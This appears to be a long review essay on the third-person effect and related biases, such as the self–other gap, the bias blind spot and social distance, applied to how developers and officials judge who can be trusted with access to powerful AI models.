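# The third-person effect in judgments about who can be trusted with powerful AI

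## The third-person effect and the question of who gets powerful AI

The third-person effect is the tendency to think that a persuasive message influences other people more than oneself, and to act on that belief. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the effect in 1983, in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, and thought it might help explain censorship. A censor has to read the book or watch the film before banning it, often with more attention than an ordinary reader or viewer would give it. Yet Davison noted that censors never admit to being influenced themselves, and that they always see the danger as being to other people, with their "impressionable minds". He suspected that something similar lay behind religious leaders' fear of heretical propaganda and rulers' fear of dissent.

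The observation is relevant to anyone who decides who may use an AI model. These decisions tend to fall to the staff of the company that built the model, who test it before anyone else does, and to the officials who advise or regulate that company. These people already have access or could easily get it, and a rule that keeps the model from the public usually leaves their own access in place. This may be reasonable, since some people are more careful than others and some want to do harm. But if nearly everyone feels safer than the next person, including those who are wrong, then a person's feeling of being safer is weak evidence that they are.

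### The hypothesis and its two parts

Davison's hypothesis has two parts, and one could be true without the other. The perceptual part is that people in the audience for a persuasive message will expect it to affect others more than themselves. The behavioural part is that people may act because of the effect they expect a message to have on others, whether or not they belong to its intended audience. Monck (2007), in *The Third Person Effect*, quotes Davison's conclusion that a message may achieve its effect through people who merely anticipate a reaction in somebody else. The name refers to the grammatical third person. In a passage that Rössler (2010) reproduces in *Wie Menschen die Wirkungen politischer Medienberichterstattung wahrnehmen*, Davison writes that the greatest impact will seem to be on "them", the third persons, and not on "me" or "you".

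Two anecdotes set him thinking, and each illustrates a different half of the hypothesis. He heard the older one in 1949 or 1950. During the Second World War, Japanese forces dropped leaflets on a unit of black American soldiers at Iwo Jima, telling them that this was a white man's war, that Japan had no quarrel with them and that they should surrender or desert. Nothing indicated that the leaflets swayed any soldier, but the army withdrew the unit the next day. Park (2002), in *A Test of the Third-Person Effect in Public Relations*, writes that the leaflets caused the withdrawal because white officials worried about how the soldiers would respond to them. That explanation is plausible, but armies move units for many reasons, and the order of events does not prove it. If it is right, the leaflets led to the unit's removal from the battle without persuading any of its soldiers.

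The other anecdote comes from West Germany, where Davison was studying the influence of the press on foreign policy, in work that Rössler dates to 1957. Davison asked journalists how much their editorials influenced readers. They repeatedly told him that the editorials had very little effect on "people like you and me", but quite a lot on the ordinary reader. He could find no evidence to support this. The journalists explicitly compared themselves with others, but nobody acted on the comparison, whereas in the leaflet story someone acted, but there is no record of how the officers thought they themselves would have responded to an enemy leaflet.

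Davison also ran four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each. On average, participants thought that other New York voters had paid more attention than they had to a theme in a campaign for governor, that television advertising had more effect on other children than it had once had on them, and that early primary results and presidential campaign messages swayed other voters more. These samples are too small to be strong evidence. Monck quotes a larger example from the article, based on two polls by the Opinion Research Corporation in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude towards Jews in the United States, but in one of the polls over half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. These answers are hard to reconcile, and we can't tell from them which is mistaken. Davison saw the problem and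 asked whether people might be underestimating the effects on themselves instead of overestimating the effects on others. Researchers have since found this gap between the two estimates many times, but have had more difficulty establishing which estimate is wrong.

They have needed finer terms than Davison's. *Presumed influence* is how strongly a person believes a message affects some group, regardless of its actual effect. The *self–other gap* is the difference between what a person expects of others and what they expect of themselves. Many researchers call this gap the third-person perception when it concerns media. In *Thinking about the media*, a review of the field, McLeod, Wise and Perryman (2017) reserve "effect" for the consequences of that perception. The *behavioural component* is the part that concerns action. Perloff and Shen (2023), in *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After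 Davison Penned It*, likewise separate the gap from its behavioural corollary.

The difference between presumed influence and the gap matters in practice. A person may want a message banned simply because they think it is powerful, without any opinion about their own immunity. A separate theory covers this possibility, holding that people react to what they think the media do to others, and not necessarily to the content. The encyclopedia entry *The influence of presumed media influence* traces this theory back to Davison. Rössler thinks it conceivable that, for politicians and journalists in particular, only the absolute strength of the presumed influence matters. His example is the televised debate between candidates for German chancellor. The two camps spent weeks haggling over the rules because everyone involved assumed that the debates could swing voters, which research only partly confirms.

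Rössler also quotes a thought experiment from another media researcher, Früh. Suppose that the media influenced nobody directly, but everybody believed that the media influenced everybody else. The media would still affect everyone, because people would act on that belief. A ban, or broad public support for one, is therefore no evidence that the banned material influences people directly.

Researchers have studied censorship more than any other action. Paxton (1995), in *The third-person effect and attitudes toward freedom of expression*, sets out the reasoning that scholars had suspected: people want to restrict a message to protect others they believe it harms, although they do not think it has harmed them. Park gives the example of parents who want a device that blocks television programmes because they fear for their children, not for themselves. She adds that people can also act to promote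 messages that seem beneficial. Scholars still dispute whether the gap itself drives any of this. The editor who introduces *Another Point of View* (2023), a collection of scholars' replies to Perloff and Shen, accepts that the gap and support for restrictions are correlated, but warns against taking this as proof that one causes the other.

The gap sometimes reverses in a *first-person effect*, where people see themselves as more influenced than others, usually by something desirable. The evidence is mixed. McLeod and colleagues report one study in which people thought the climate documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* had done them more good than it had done others, and another in which hospital workers thought posters about hand washing worked better on everybody else. *The first-person effect* (Moser, Soucek and colleagues, 2025) may explain part of this difference. In three studies, participants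 saw mock advertisements and answered separate questions about thinking and behaviour. They expected socially desirable messages, such as advertisements for non-profit causes, to make them reflect more than others would. When asked about behaviour, they still expected others to be the ones who changed. People seem more willing to take credit for thinking about a good cause than to say that an advertisement got them to do something.

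Both directions of the gap fit *self-enhancement*, the tendency to rate oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants. It is flattering to think oneself immune to cigarette advertising and thoughtful about charity. Self-enhancement is only one of several candidate explanations, but it matters for AI because it could also affect judgments about things other than persuasion.

### What access to an AI model means

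A model of this kind is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or *weights*. Developers, the companies and laboratories that build such models, produce these numbers by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A *frontier model* is one that is among the most capable in existence at the time, so a model can lose the label within months even if it hasn't changed.

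When a developer offers a model as a service, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can then keep records, refuse some requests, close accounts, and add safeguards, such as training and filters that make the model decline to help someone break into a computer network. These safeguards also hinder honest work, because people defending a network have to look for the same holes as people attacking it. Some developers now respond with *trusted access*, which means deciding which users qualify and giving only them a restricted model or a version with fewer safeguards.

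With *open weights*, the developer publishes the file itself, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and alter it, including by training the safeguards away. A developer that misjudges a user of its service can cut that user off the next day, but it cannot undo a release of weights, which applies to everyone who will ever hold a copy, most of whom the developer will never hear of.

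### Three kinds of trust

Arguments about these arrangements use the word "trust" for at least three different things.

One kind of trust is trust that a person can resist persuasion when they read what a model writes, whether a political argument, an advertisement or a flattering reply, and not be moved when they should not be. This is Davison's subject, with AI as a new source of messages. Someone who worries that the public will fall for AI-written propaganda, but does not worry about falling for it themselves, is making a third-person judgment in the strict sense.

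Another kind of trust is trust not to misuse a tool. *Misuse* means using an AI system to cause harm or gain illegitimate power, whether the user is an outsider with an account or an employee of the developer. Misuse does not depend on a message persuading anyone. The risk depends on what the user wants and how well they keep to their own standards when they have something to gain. A person can be hard to fool but dishonest, or gullible but honest, so evidence about one kind of trust does not transfer to the other. Rössler uses the term "third-person effect" only for perceptions of media effects, not for every mistaken belief about other people. By that definition, a researcher who thinks "I would use this model responsibly, but most people would not" shows a self–other gap but not a third-person effect.

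People can support restricting a tool even if they think the average user is as decent as they are, because a rule that covers a million users has to account for the worst of them. It would be a mistake to attribute that view to vanity.

The remaining kind is trust to build and hold the most powerful systems. It applies mainly to organisations: developers, and perhaps governments. The organisation has to be competent enough to protect the weights from theft. It also needs the right aims, and has to keep them under commercial pressure and after its present leaders leave. Because it decides who else gets access, misjudging itself also affects everyone whose access it controls. An engineer's sincere belief in their own honesty is very little evidence that the organisation meets these requirements, because the comparison is between "us" and "them", and "us" includes colleagues, investors and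 successors.

The classic literature covers only resistance to persuasion. McLeod and colleagues counted about 200 articles on the third-person perception since 1992, and they list subjects such as news, entertainment, advertising, music, pornography and video games. Respondents in these studies judge how much some content affects people, not whether they themselves would steal or whether their employer should hold a dangerous technology.

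For those questions, the argument has to rely on related findings. One is optimistic bias, the habit of judging oneself less likely than others to suffer some misfortune. McLeod and colleagues suggest that the third-person perception may be a special case of this bias. Another is people's general tendency to think they are better than average. The editor's introduction to *Another Point of View* raises the possibility that the gap in media judgments is just another example of this tendency, like that of drivers, doctors and college professors who assume they outperform their peers. If so, we would expect people to overrate their honesty and their fitness to hold power as well as their resistance to propaganda.

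The expectation is reasonable, but it depends on an explanation that researchers have not agreed on. McLeod and colleagues say the most common explanation for the third-person perception is that people are protecting their egos, but they also cite several studies that cast doubt on it. Direct evidence about how people rate their own morality is therefore more useful here than any extension of Davison's idea. Nobody appears to have measured the gap among AI developers or the officials who oversee them, so a claim that it shapes their decisions is an inference from studies of other people.

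## How the self–other gap is measured and where the error lies

Researchers usually measure the gap with two questions. They show people an advertisement or a news report, then ask how much it would influence them and how much it would influence some other group, such as their classmates or the general public. People answer on a numbered scale, often from 1 for "not at all" to 7 for "very much". The gap is the difference between the two answers:

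*self–other gap = presumed influence on others − presumed influence on self*

*This Unfavorable Poll Result for My Candidate Doesn't Affect Me but Others* (2023), a study of reactions to election polls, uses the same formula, written as PMI3 − PMI1, where the numerals stand for the third and first person. A positive result is the usual third-person pattern, and a negative one is a first-person effect. Subtraction discards the level of the ratings. Someone who answers 6 for others and 4 for themselves has the same gap as someone who answers 3 and 1, but thinks the message is far more powerful.

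A scale from "not at all" to "very much" also cannot record that a message backfired. Patrick Meirick, a contributor to *Another Point of View*, studied political advertising with scales that ran in both directions. On average, people who saw an advertisement for a candidate from the other side said it made them like that candidate less. It is hard to know how they would have answered on the ordinary scale.

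### How reliable the gap is

In 2000 Paul, Salwen and Dupagne published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, of 32 published and unpublished studies. The overall effect was r = .50, which is large by the standards of social science; 0 would mean that people on average rate themselves and others alike. Squaring r gives .25, so roughly a quarter of the variation in the ratings is associated with whether the rating is about oneself or someone else. The effect was larger in non-random samples and among college students, perhaps because students think they are cleverer than other people. Because students are easy to study, estimates in the literature may well be too high for the general population.

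Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, pooled 372 effect sizes from 106 studies and found that differences in research procedure did not affect the gap. Its size varied with how desirable the message's influence seemed, how vulnerable the other people seemed, whether they resembled the respondent, and whether they were a likely audience for the material. The effect of likely audience suggests that some of the gap is sensible. If I think other people watch far more of a programme than I do, I can expect it to affect them more without flattering myself.

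The questions themselves might produce the gap, because people who have just rated others may then compare themselves favorably. *Measuring the 3rd-Person Effect of News* (Price and Tewksbury, 1996) tested this in two experiments with 287 participants, using questions about news coverage of the Whitewater affair, the O. J. Simpson murder trial and similar stories. Some participants had no comparison to make because they answered only the question about themselves or only the question about others. The gap still appeared, and their average ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who answered both.

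The order of the questions had no overall effect either, but it interacted with political knowledge. When the question about others came first, participants who knew more about politics reported less influence on themselves. Price and Tewksbury found this again for two of the three news stories in their second experiment. Question order may therefore widen the gap among well-informed people, though it does not create the gap. Order also shifted both ratings in the 2023 poll study.

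Douglas, Sutton and Stathi (2010), in *Why I am less persuaded than you*, later found a large gap even though no student rated both themselves and others. They randomly assigned 132 students to judge how much six advertisements would influence either themselves or other undergraduates. The advertisements were for products such as fast food and mobile phones, and had no text beyond the product's name. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 1.53 for the self and 3.03 for others.

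### Why a gap does not show who is wrong

None of this shows that any particular person is mistaken. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* (Tiedge, Silverblatt and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey of two cities in the American Midwest in which almost 90% of respondents judged that the mass media influenced others more than themselves. They could all be right. Suppose an advertisement moves ten people in a hundred by ten points each and has no effect on the other ninety. The average change is one point, so ninety people can truthfully say that the advertisement influenced them less than average.

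An average gap above zero means that somebody has made an error. If everyone judged correctly, the average self-rating and the average rating of others would both equal the real average change in the group, so the average gap would be zero for any message. In the example, ninety people have a gap of 1 and ten have a gap of −9, which adds up to zero. We can't tell from the average who made the error, because any given person with a positive gap could be judging correctly, as the ninety do.

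The argument also holds only if the respondents are a fair sample of the group they are judging. If students say that the general public is easier to sway than they are, the students may be right, and the arithmetic of averages can't show otherwise.

Even when a group has clearly made an error, there are two places where it could be. Davison's question about which estimate is wrong can take the form of a sum:

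*average gap = (presumed influence on others − actual influence) + (actual influence − presumed influence on self)*

The first bracket is how much people overestimate the influence on others, and the second is how much they underestimate the influence on themselves. Actual influence appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. Surveys that ask only the standard two questions therefore can't answer Davison's question, however many are run. Researchers also have to measure how far people's attitudes actually moved.

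### Gunther against Cohen

A few early studies compared people's estimates of influence with its actual effect, and they reached opposite conclusions. *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* (Douglas and Sutton, 2004) describes their methods. In 1991, Gunther had one group read a negative newspaper article about an American police chief, while a control group did not. Participants rated the chief from −9 to +9, and the difference between the two groups served as the article's actual effect. They also rated how much the article changed, or would change, their own attitude and other people's, using a separate 19-point scale with "no change" in the middle. The self-ratings were closer to the actual effect, so people seemed to judge themselves fairly well and overestimate how easily others are influenced. Gunther and Thorson reported the same pattern for commercials in 1992.

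Cohen and colleagues used a very similar method in a 1988 experiment on defamation. Participants' estimates of the effect on *others* were closer to the actual effect than their estimates for themselves, so the error seemed to be in the self-estimates.

Douglas and Sutton object that both teams compared numbers from two different scales. Answering +2 to "how much did this change your attitude?" does not necessarily mean moving two points on the scale for liking the police chief. Suppose that readers' attitudes moved by two points, and that they rated the change as 1 for themselves and 2 for others. Taken at face value, their ratings were right for others and too low for themselves. But if they used one step on the change scale to mean two points of attitude, they were right about themselves and overestimated the change in others as four points. The same answers support either conclusion,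 depending on how the two scales correspond, which nobody had measured.

### Putting both estimates in the same units

Douglas and Sutton dealt with this in their main measure by asking people what they thought now and what they had thought before, then calculating the difference themselves instead of asking people how much they had changed. In their first two studies, they also asked students about their own classmates, so participants belonged to the group they were judging.

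In Study 1, psychology students in New Zealand rated their agreement with six statements about gun control on a seven-point scale, then estimated how their classmates would answer. A week later, 65 of the 80 came back and read a text against gun control from an American website. They then responded to the same statements four times: for their own view now, their own view before reading, their classmates' view now, and their classmates' view before reading.

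The students had become more favourable to guns by 0.45 points on average, but they saw a change of only 0.07 in themselves, compared with 0.33 in their classmates. They saw so little change in themselves because they misremembered their starting point. Their average at the first session had been 2.67, but they now recalled it as 3.04, close to their new average of 3.11. The table also gives the figures from the two later studies, and its last three columns apply the calculation given earlier.

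| Douglas and Sutton's studies | Change seen in self | Change seen in others | Actual change | Gap | Overrating of others | Underrating of self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, against gun control | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| Study 2, for fossil fuels | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Study 3, against fossil fuels | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

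In Study 1, the students underestimated their own change by an amount larger than the self–other gap. If anything, they also underestimated their classmates' change, though that difference was not statistically significant.

The students got the size of their classmates' change roughly right, but only by revising their view of where their classmates had started. They placed their classmates at 3.75 in the first session and at 3.79 after the reading, a rise of only 0.04. The estimated change was 0.33 because, looking back, they put the starting point at 3.46. Study 1 also had no control group, so the students' views might have drifted during the week for other reasons. Some students might not have taken "before reading the material" to mean "last week".

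Study 2 avoids most of these problems. Douglas and Sutton randomly divided 87 students into two groups. One group read a text claiming that fossil fuels do no harm to the environment, and the control group only gave its opinions. Readers averaged 2.42 on the scale and the control group 1.91, an actual effect of 0.51. Readers estimated that the text had changed their own attitudes by 0.18 and their classmates' by 0.54. Their estimate of their classmates' original attitudes, 2.41, was identical to the control group's, so they had not needed to adjust it to judge the change in their classmates accurately. Douglas and Sutton think this study may deserve more confidence than the other two.

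In Study 3, Douglas and Sutton reversed the message. They recruited 92 friends and relatives of students, and the experimental group read an argument that fossil fuels damage the climate. Participants underestimated its influence on themselves, reporting a change of 0.35 points when the actual effect was 0.57, and they thought the effect on others was 0.70. Douglas and Sutton had expected people to exaggerate the argument's influence on themselves because its conclusion is a respectable thing to believe.

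The design was weaker here. Readers ended up at 6.20 on a scale with a maximum of 7, which left little room for movement. Nobody checked whether participants saw the message as desirable, and most people have not formed a view of "friends and family of social psychology students" as a group.

All three results point to the self as the main source of error, but the samples are small and come from students and their acquaintances in one country. Only about 43 people read the message in each of Studies 2 and 3, so finding no significant error about others is weak evidence that people judge others correctly. In Study 3, participants overrated the effect on others by 0.13, which is nearly a quarter of the actual effect and more than a third of the gap. That error might have been statistically significant in a larger sample.

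Douglas and Sutton also asked the standard questions. People with a large gap on those questions would be expected to show a large gap in the before-and-after ratings too, but the correlation was −.06 in Study 1, a moderate .40 in Study 2 and .05 in Study 3. Douglas and Sutton blame flaws in Studies 1 and 3 for the weak correlations, and they may be right. But "how much would this influence you?" may also measure something other than the change people see when they compare their past and present views. If so, showing where the error lies in the before-and-after ratings does not show where it lies in the hundred or so studies that used the standard questions.

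### Polls and false headlines

Later work has found errors in people's judgments of both themselves and others. Chung, Heo and Moon (2018), in *Perceived Versus Actual Polling Effects*, had 308 people evaluate political candidates before and after seeing an election poll result, and compared the actual change with the change people perceived. Voters tended to underestimate how much the poll had affected them and overestimate how much it had affected others.

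A possible reason, in Meirick's account of this experiment, is false consensus, the habit of assuming that others react as one does oneself. Some voters moved towards the candidate who was ahead in the poll and others moved away, and both groups wrongly thought that other people had moved further than they had in the same direction. False consensus may also help to reconcile the findings. Douglas and Sutton's texts moved their readers one way on average, so assuming that others had moved in that direction would have helped people judge the change accurately. A poll moves people in opposite directions, and these movements partly cancel out in the electorate as a whole.

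The error people make about themselves also varies. In *Why Do People Underestimate Polling Effects?*, Heo, Moon and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,001 people in two panels, questioning each person twice. People underestimated a poll's influence on them when it had weakened the opinion they already held, but not when it had strengthened it. This held whether they had moved with the poll or against it. People seem most likely to miss influence that weakens their opinions, which is probably the kind they would most want to know about.

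Other researchers have measured people's performance instead of changes in their attitudes. *Why we should rethink the third-person effect* (Lyons, 2022) used three nationally representative American surveys, with 10,004 respondents in all, to compare how susceptible people thought they were to false news with how they did on behavioural measures. Of those who thought themselves less susceptible than others, 62–68% were less susceptible than average, and Lyons concludes that some of the gap is "earned".

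That is not much better than chance. About half of any random group would pass the same test, or more than half if a few very gullible people pull the average down. Roughly a third of the people who felt less susceptible than others had no basis for it.

People who correctly believe they are above average can still misjudge by how much. In related research by Lyons, summarised by the University of Utah, people judged the accuracy of Facebook headlines and then rated their ability to tell true from false. About 90% put themselves above average. Three in four rated themselves too highly, and on average respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles above their actual score. For example, someone at the 60th percentile who claims to be at the 82nd is above average but overconfident. These results bear only indirectly on the brackets in Davison's sum, because spotting a false headline is different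 from resisting an argument.

### What each error means for a rule

An official might want to keep a very persuasive chatbot away from the public while continuing to use it, believing that it would sway most people but not officials. Two mistakes could produce this belief, and each calls for a different correction.

If the official overestimates how easily other people are influenced, the restriction is suspect, because it protects the public from an influence that is smaller than the official thinks. McLeod, Eveland and Nathanson (1997), quoted by Douglas and Sutton, argued that if people overestimate the effects on others, the resulting desire to censor is "built on a flawed foundation". Such overestimates can happen. Christen and colleagues (2002) recount a study by Perloff in which partisans expected news footage to sway neutral viewers, but the footage did not change those viewers' attitudes.

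How much people fear a message can also depend heavily on how easily they think others are swayed by it. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) surveyed people in Britain and the United States and found that the belief that others are more vulnerable than oneself was the strongest predictor of how dangerous people thought misinformation was. This finding does not show whether respondents were wrong about others.

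If the official is right about the public and wrong about officials, the restriction may be sensible, but exempting officials from it is suspect. Urging the official to think better of the public would replace a true belief with a false one. The remedy is for officials to trust themselves less, by accepting the same rule or by letting someone else check how the chatbot is affecting their opinions. Douglas and Sutton favour this reading and suggest that support for censorship may rest on a realistic view of the effect on others. They inferred this from how people judged attitude change and did not measure support for censorship.

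It also leaves out another error in their own data. Students in Study 1 were about right on how far their classmates had moved, but badly wrong on where their classmates stood. They put the class at 3.79 after the reading, when it was at 3.11. So someone who restricts a message because they fear where people will end up can be too pessimistic even if they judge the message's effect accurately.

The evidence so far gives more reason to doubt people's case for exempting themselves than their case for restricting others. People underestimated how much their own views had changed in all three of Douglas and Sutton's studies and in both later poll studies, at least when the poll went against what they already thought. They overestimated the change in others less consistently. This error was clear in the 2018 poll experiment, but absent or too small to confirm in Douglas and Sutton's studies. Gunther's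 results point the other way, but they depend on the mismatched scales.

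## Why people judge themselves to be the exception

Douglas and Sutton's studies suggest that people mostly misjudge themselves rather than others. If vanity is the cause, people should exempt themselves most where their pride is at stake, but if they can't see what influences them, they might do it everywhere. McLeod and colleagues, in their 2017 review, thought that several causes probably contribute under different conditions.

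### Self-enhancement

If self-enhancement causes the gap, people should judge themselves less influenced than others when being influenced is embarrassing, and more influenced when it is something to be proud of.

Meirick (2005), in *Rethinking the Target Corollary*, tested both predictions on 323 American undergraduates. He asked them how cigarette advertisements, anti-tobacco advertisements and public service announcements about drunk driving affected the chance that various people would smoke or drive drunk. As in his work on political advertising, the scale ran in both directions, from 0 ("much less likely") to 8 ("much more likely"), with 4 meaning no effect. A successful cigarette advertisement would score high and a successful health campaign low.

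| Average rating of the effect on | Cigarette advertisements | Anti-tobacco advertisements | Drunk-driving announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yourself | 2.64 | 2.39 | 2.01 |
| Your friends | 3.60 | 3.00 | 2.54 |
| University students | 4.68 | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| The public in general | 5.38 | 3.56 | 3.18 |

The students thought that cigarette advertising worked better on other people and that both health campaigns worked better on themselves. This first-person effect for the campaigns appeared with all nine comparison groups in the study. The students' ratings of themselves are also hard to believe. On average, they thought cigarette advertisements discouraged them from smoking nearly as well as anti-smoking advertisements did. Some students may well react against tobacco advertising, but it would be odd if the advertising were that effective at preventing smoking.

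A more direct test is to change how people feel about themselves and see whether the gap changes. Someone whose self-image has just been boosted should have less need to feel superior to the audience of an advertisement. *On the Substitutability of the Third-Person Perception* (Tal-Or and Tsfati, 2007) reports that earlier attempts to shrink the gap this way had largely failed. Tal-Or and Tsfati also tested the reverse, whether the gap reduced people's use of other ways to maintain a good self-image. They found some substitution, but only within a single area of a person's self-image. This supports a narrower version of the explanation, in which people protect the particular thing they pride themselves on rather than their self-esteem in general.

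Self-enhancement also doesn't easily explain why people think some good messages work better on others. Besides the posters about hand washing, McLeod and colleagues list sex education and rap lyrics that condemn violence against women. A defender could reply that being easily led is embarrassing, even towards something good. That may be true, but then self-enhancement is compatible with either result, and a first-person effect is weaker evidence for it than it seemed. An experiment by Falces and colleagues (2011), also described in the review, may help make the prediction more specific. A health campaign with weak arguments produced the third-person pattern, and one with strong arguments produced the first-person pattern. Perhaps people are proud to be persuaded by a good argument and ashamed to be persuaded by a bad one.

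### The bias blind spot

People may also sincerely fail to notice what is influencing them. The *bias blind spot* is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), and they explained it partly by introspection. When people wonder whether they have been biased, they look inward for signs of it, but most biases leave none, so they conclude that they were objective. Douglas and Sutton's students, who misremembered their old opinions as being close to their new ones, would have found no signs either. We can't look inside other people in this way, so we judge them by what they say and do.

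The rest of the explanation is *naive realism*, the assumption that one sees the world as it is. If I assume I am looking at the facts and you disagree with me, I will conclude that something is distorting your view.

Pronin and colleagues described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students might have good grounds to think they reason better than the average American, so a second survey asked 30 students about their own classmates. The gap was smaller, with ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates.

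The second survey also covered procrastination, fear of public speaking and the *planning fallacy*, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. People do notice these faults in themselves, though sometimes only after a deadline has passed. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these faults, but the difference was not statistically significant. If vanity alone explained why people see themselves as the exception, the students should have denied these faults too.

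The researchers then surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a wider range of biases to try to separate vanity from lack of awareness. They couldn't, because the biases that are hard to notice in oneself were mostly the embarrassing ones, so the travellers might have denied them for either reason. Pronin and colleagues suspect that the two reinforce each other, since people who know about a fault but can't get rid of it tend to decide that everybody has it and that it is forgivable.

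In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits, including objectivity and selfishness. They then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, 24% said it would rate them less favorably, 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. At most 46 of the 79, or 58%, could have been in the better half of the group.

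The last experiment paired strangers, gave them a fake test of social intelligence, and randomly assigned one a high score and the other a low score. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than their partner did. People in these pairs thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own (4.30 against 3.57 on a seven-point scale). Most of this difference came from the high scorers, who rated the influence at 3.67 for themselves and 5.00 for their partners. The low scorers saw almost no difference. People who have passed a test may be quick to dismiss complaints about it as sour grapes, which matters for any scheme that approves some users and turns others away.

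These samples were small, but the main finding has held up. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance, then repeated the surveys and the better-than-average study with 969 participants in Hong Kong and the United States. The blind spot was large, averaging about one standard deviation. Only 18% of the 621 people in their biggest sample admitted bias after reading about the better-than-average effect, although this figure includes people who had not rated themselves above average.

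The American participants also claimed to have less trouble than other people with procrastination, public speaking and planning. This gap was only about a third of a standard deviation, but it is hard to explain by introspection, because people generally know when they are procrastinating. Chandrashekar and colleagues think the original study missed the gap because it had too few participants. The comparison group may also have mattered, since Pronin and colleagues had asked about classmates, while the biggest replication asked about the average American. The 45 students in Hong Kong, who compared themselves with the average student at their university, showed no significant gap for these faults.

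### Simple theories about other people

The gap could also come from people's beliefs about how the media work. In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland (2001) analysed people's judgments about themselves and about others separately. They found that people seem to judge effects on others by something like a "magic bullet" theory, in which more exposure to a message means more effect, but judge effects on themselves by a more complex theory, in which the effect depends on other conditions.

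One of those conditions was common sense. In Meirick's summary of the results, which concerned rap and metal lyrics, people's estimates of the effect on themselves were related to how much common sense they thought they had. Their estimates of the effect on others depended almost entirely on how often they thought those others heard the music, and not on how much common sense they thought others had. This could produce a gap between the two estimates without any vanity. For example, a man who plays violent songs every day can believe that they don't harm him because he is sensible, but that they harm teenagers because teenagers play them every day.

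Meirick tested whether the magic bullet theory extends to other messages. It mostly held for cigarette advertisements. For eight of the nine groups, the more often students thought the group saw the advertisements, the more effect they expected on it. But the students' own exposure was unrelated to the effect they saw on themselves. The theory failed for the health campaigns, where exposure was unrelated to the expected effect in 16 of 18 comparisons and had a slight negative relation to it in the other two. People seem to believe that exposure leads to influence when the message is bad, but not when it is good.

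In every case, the attitudes students attributed to a group predicted how much they thought a message would affect it, and the same was true when they judged themselves. They expected cigarette advertising to work better on people who already liked smoking, and campaigns against drunk driving to work less well on people who did not mind drunk driving. This is reasonable if they are right about the group, but it means a stereotype can determine who seems vulnerable. The students answered all the questions in one questionnaire, so some may instead have guessed a group's attitudes from the effect they imagined.

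### Social distance

The gap often grows as the "others" become more remote. Participants in Meirick's study expected cigarette advertisements to affect their friends less than fellow students, and fellow students less than the public. Researchers call this pattern the *social distance corollary*. Self-enhancement may be the reason, since our friends reflect on us and we may extend some of our own supposed immunity to them. But friends differ from the public in many ways besides distance, and one of those differences may explain the pattern instead.

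*Rethinking the social distance corollary* (Eveland, Nathanson and colleagues, 1999) reports two studies that compared social distance with exposure as predictors of the effect people expect content to have on a group. How likely people thought the group was to see the content was a strong predictor, and social distance was not. The researchers concluded that earlier findings about distance might only reflect people's guesses about who sees what.

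Meirick reached a similar result by comparing students with each other. If distance matters, the more distant a student feels from a group, the more the student should expect cigarette advertisements to affect it. This was true for the general public, but for none of the other eight groups.

Duck, Hogg and Terry (1998), in *Perceived self-other differences in persuasibility*, manipulated closeness. They told some of their 121 Australian students that the study compared people with similar tastes, and told the rest that it compared people with different tastes. They also told half the students that a colour-perception test had put them in a "blue group". The students then judged how much six television advertisements would influence themselves, members of the blue group and members of a green group.

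The gap was wider when the others had different tastes. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, whether the others belonged to the student's own colour group made no difference. That may be because the groups meant little to the students, as those in the blue group rated their identification with it at only 4.58 out of 9. In a second experiment, which used a lasting social identity instead of an invented one, both personal similarity and group membership affected the gap for the advertisements people liked least.

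In an experiment described in the 2017 review, Shen and colleagues (2015) asked some people to list similarities between themselves and the average person, and others to list differences. Listing similarities shrank the gap, and listing differences widened it. Feeling distant from others therefore probably has some effect, but less than the gap's steady rise from friends to the public would suggest.

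### Whether education and expertise protect people

The people who decide who may use powerful AI are mostly well educated, and many are experts, but the evidence gives little reason to think this makes them better judges of themselves.

In *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects*, a survey by Tiedge and colleagues, almost 90% of respondents judged themselves less influenced by the media than others. Better-educated respondents gave higher estimates of the media's influence on others, but their estimates of its influence on themselves did not rise as much. They could be correct if education helps people resist the media, but the survey did not measure actual influence.

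Lasorsa's (1989) study of *Amerika*, a television series inspired by the Cold War, is more informative because it measured both how expert people felt and how much they knew. McLeod and colleagues report that people who considered themselves politically expert showed a larger gap, but people who knew more about politics did not. General ability doesn't seem to help much either. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a 2012 study by West and colleagues that found no link between cognitive ability and the bias blind spot.

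Expertise sometimes goes with a smaller gap. Huh and Langteau (2007) studied prescription drug advertisements aimed at consumers and found a smaller gap among doctors than among the general public, but a larger one among consumer experts. Doctors may find it easy to be even-handed about these advertisements because the industry is trying to persuade their patients, not them.

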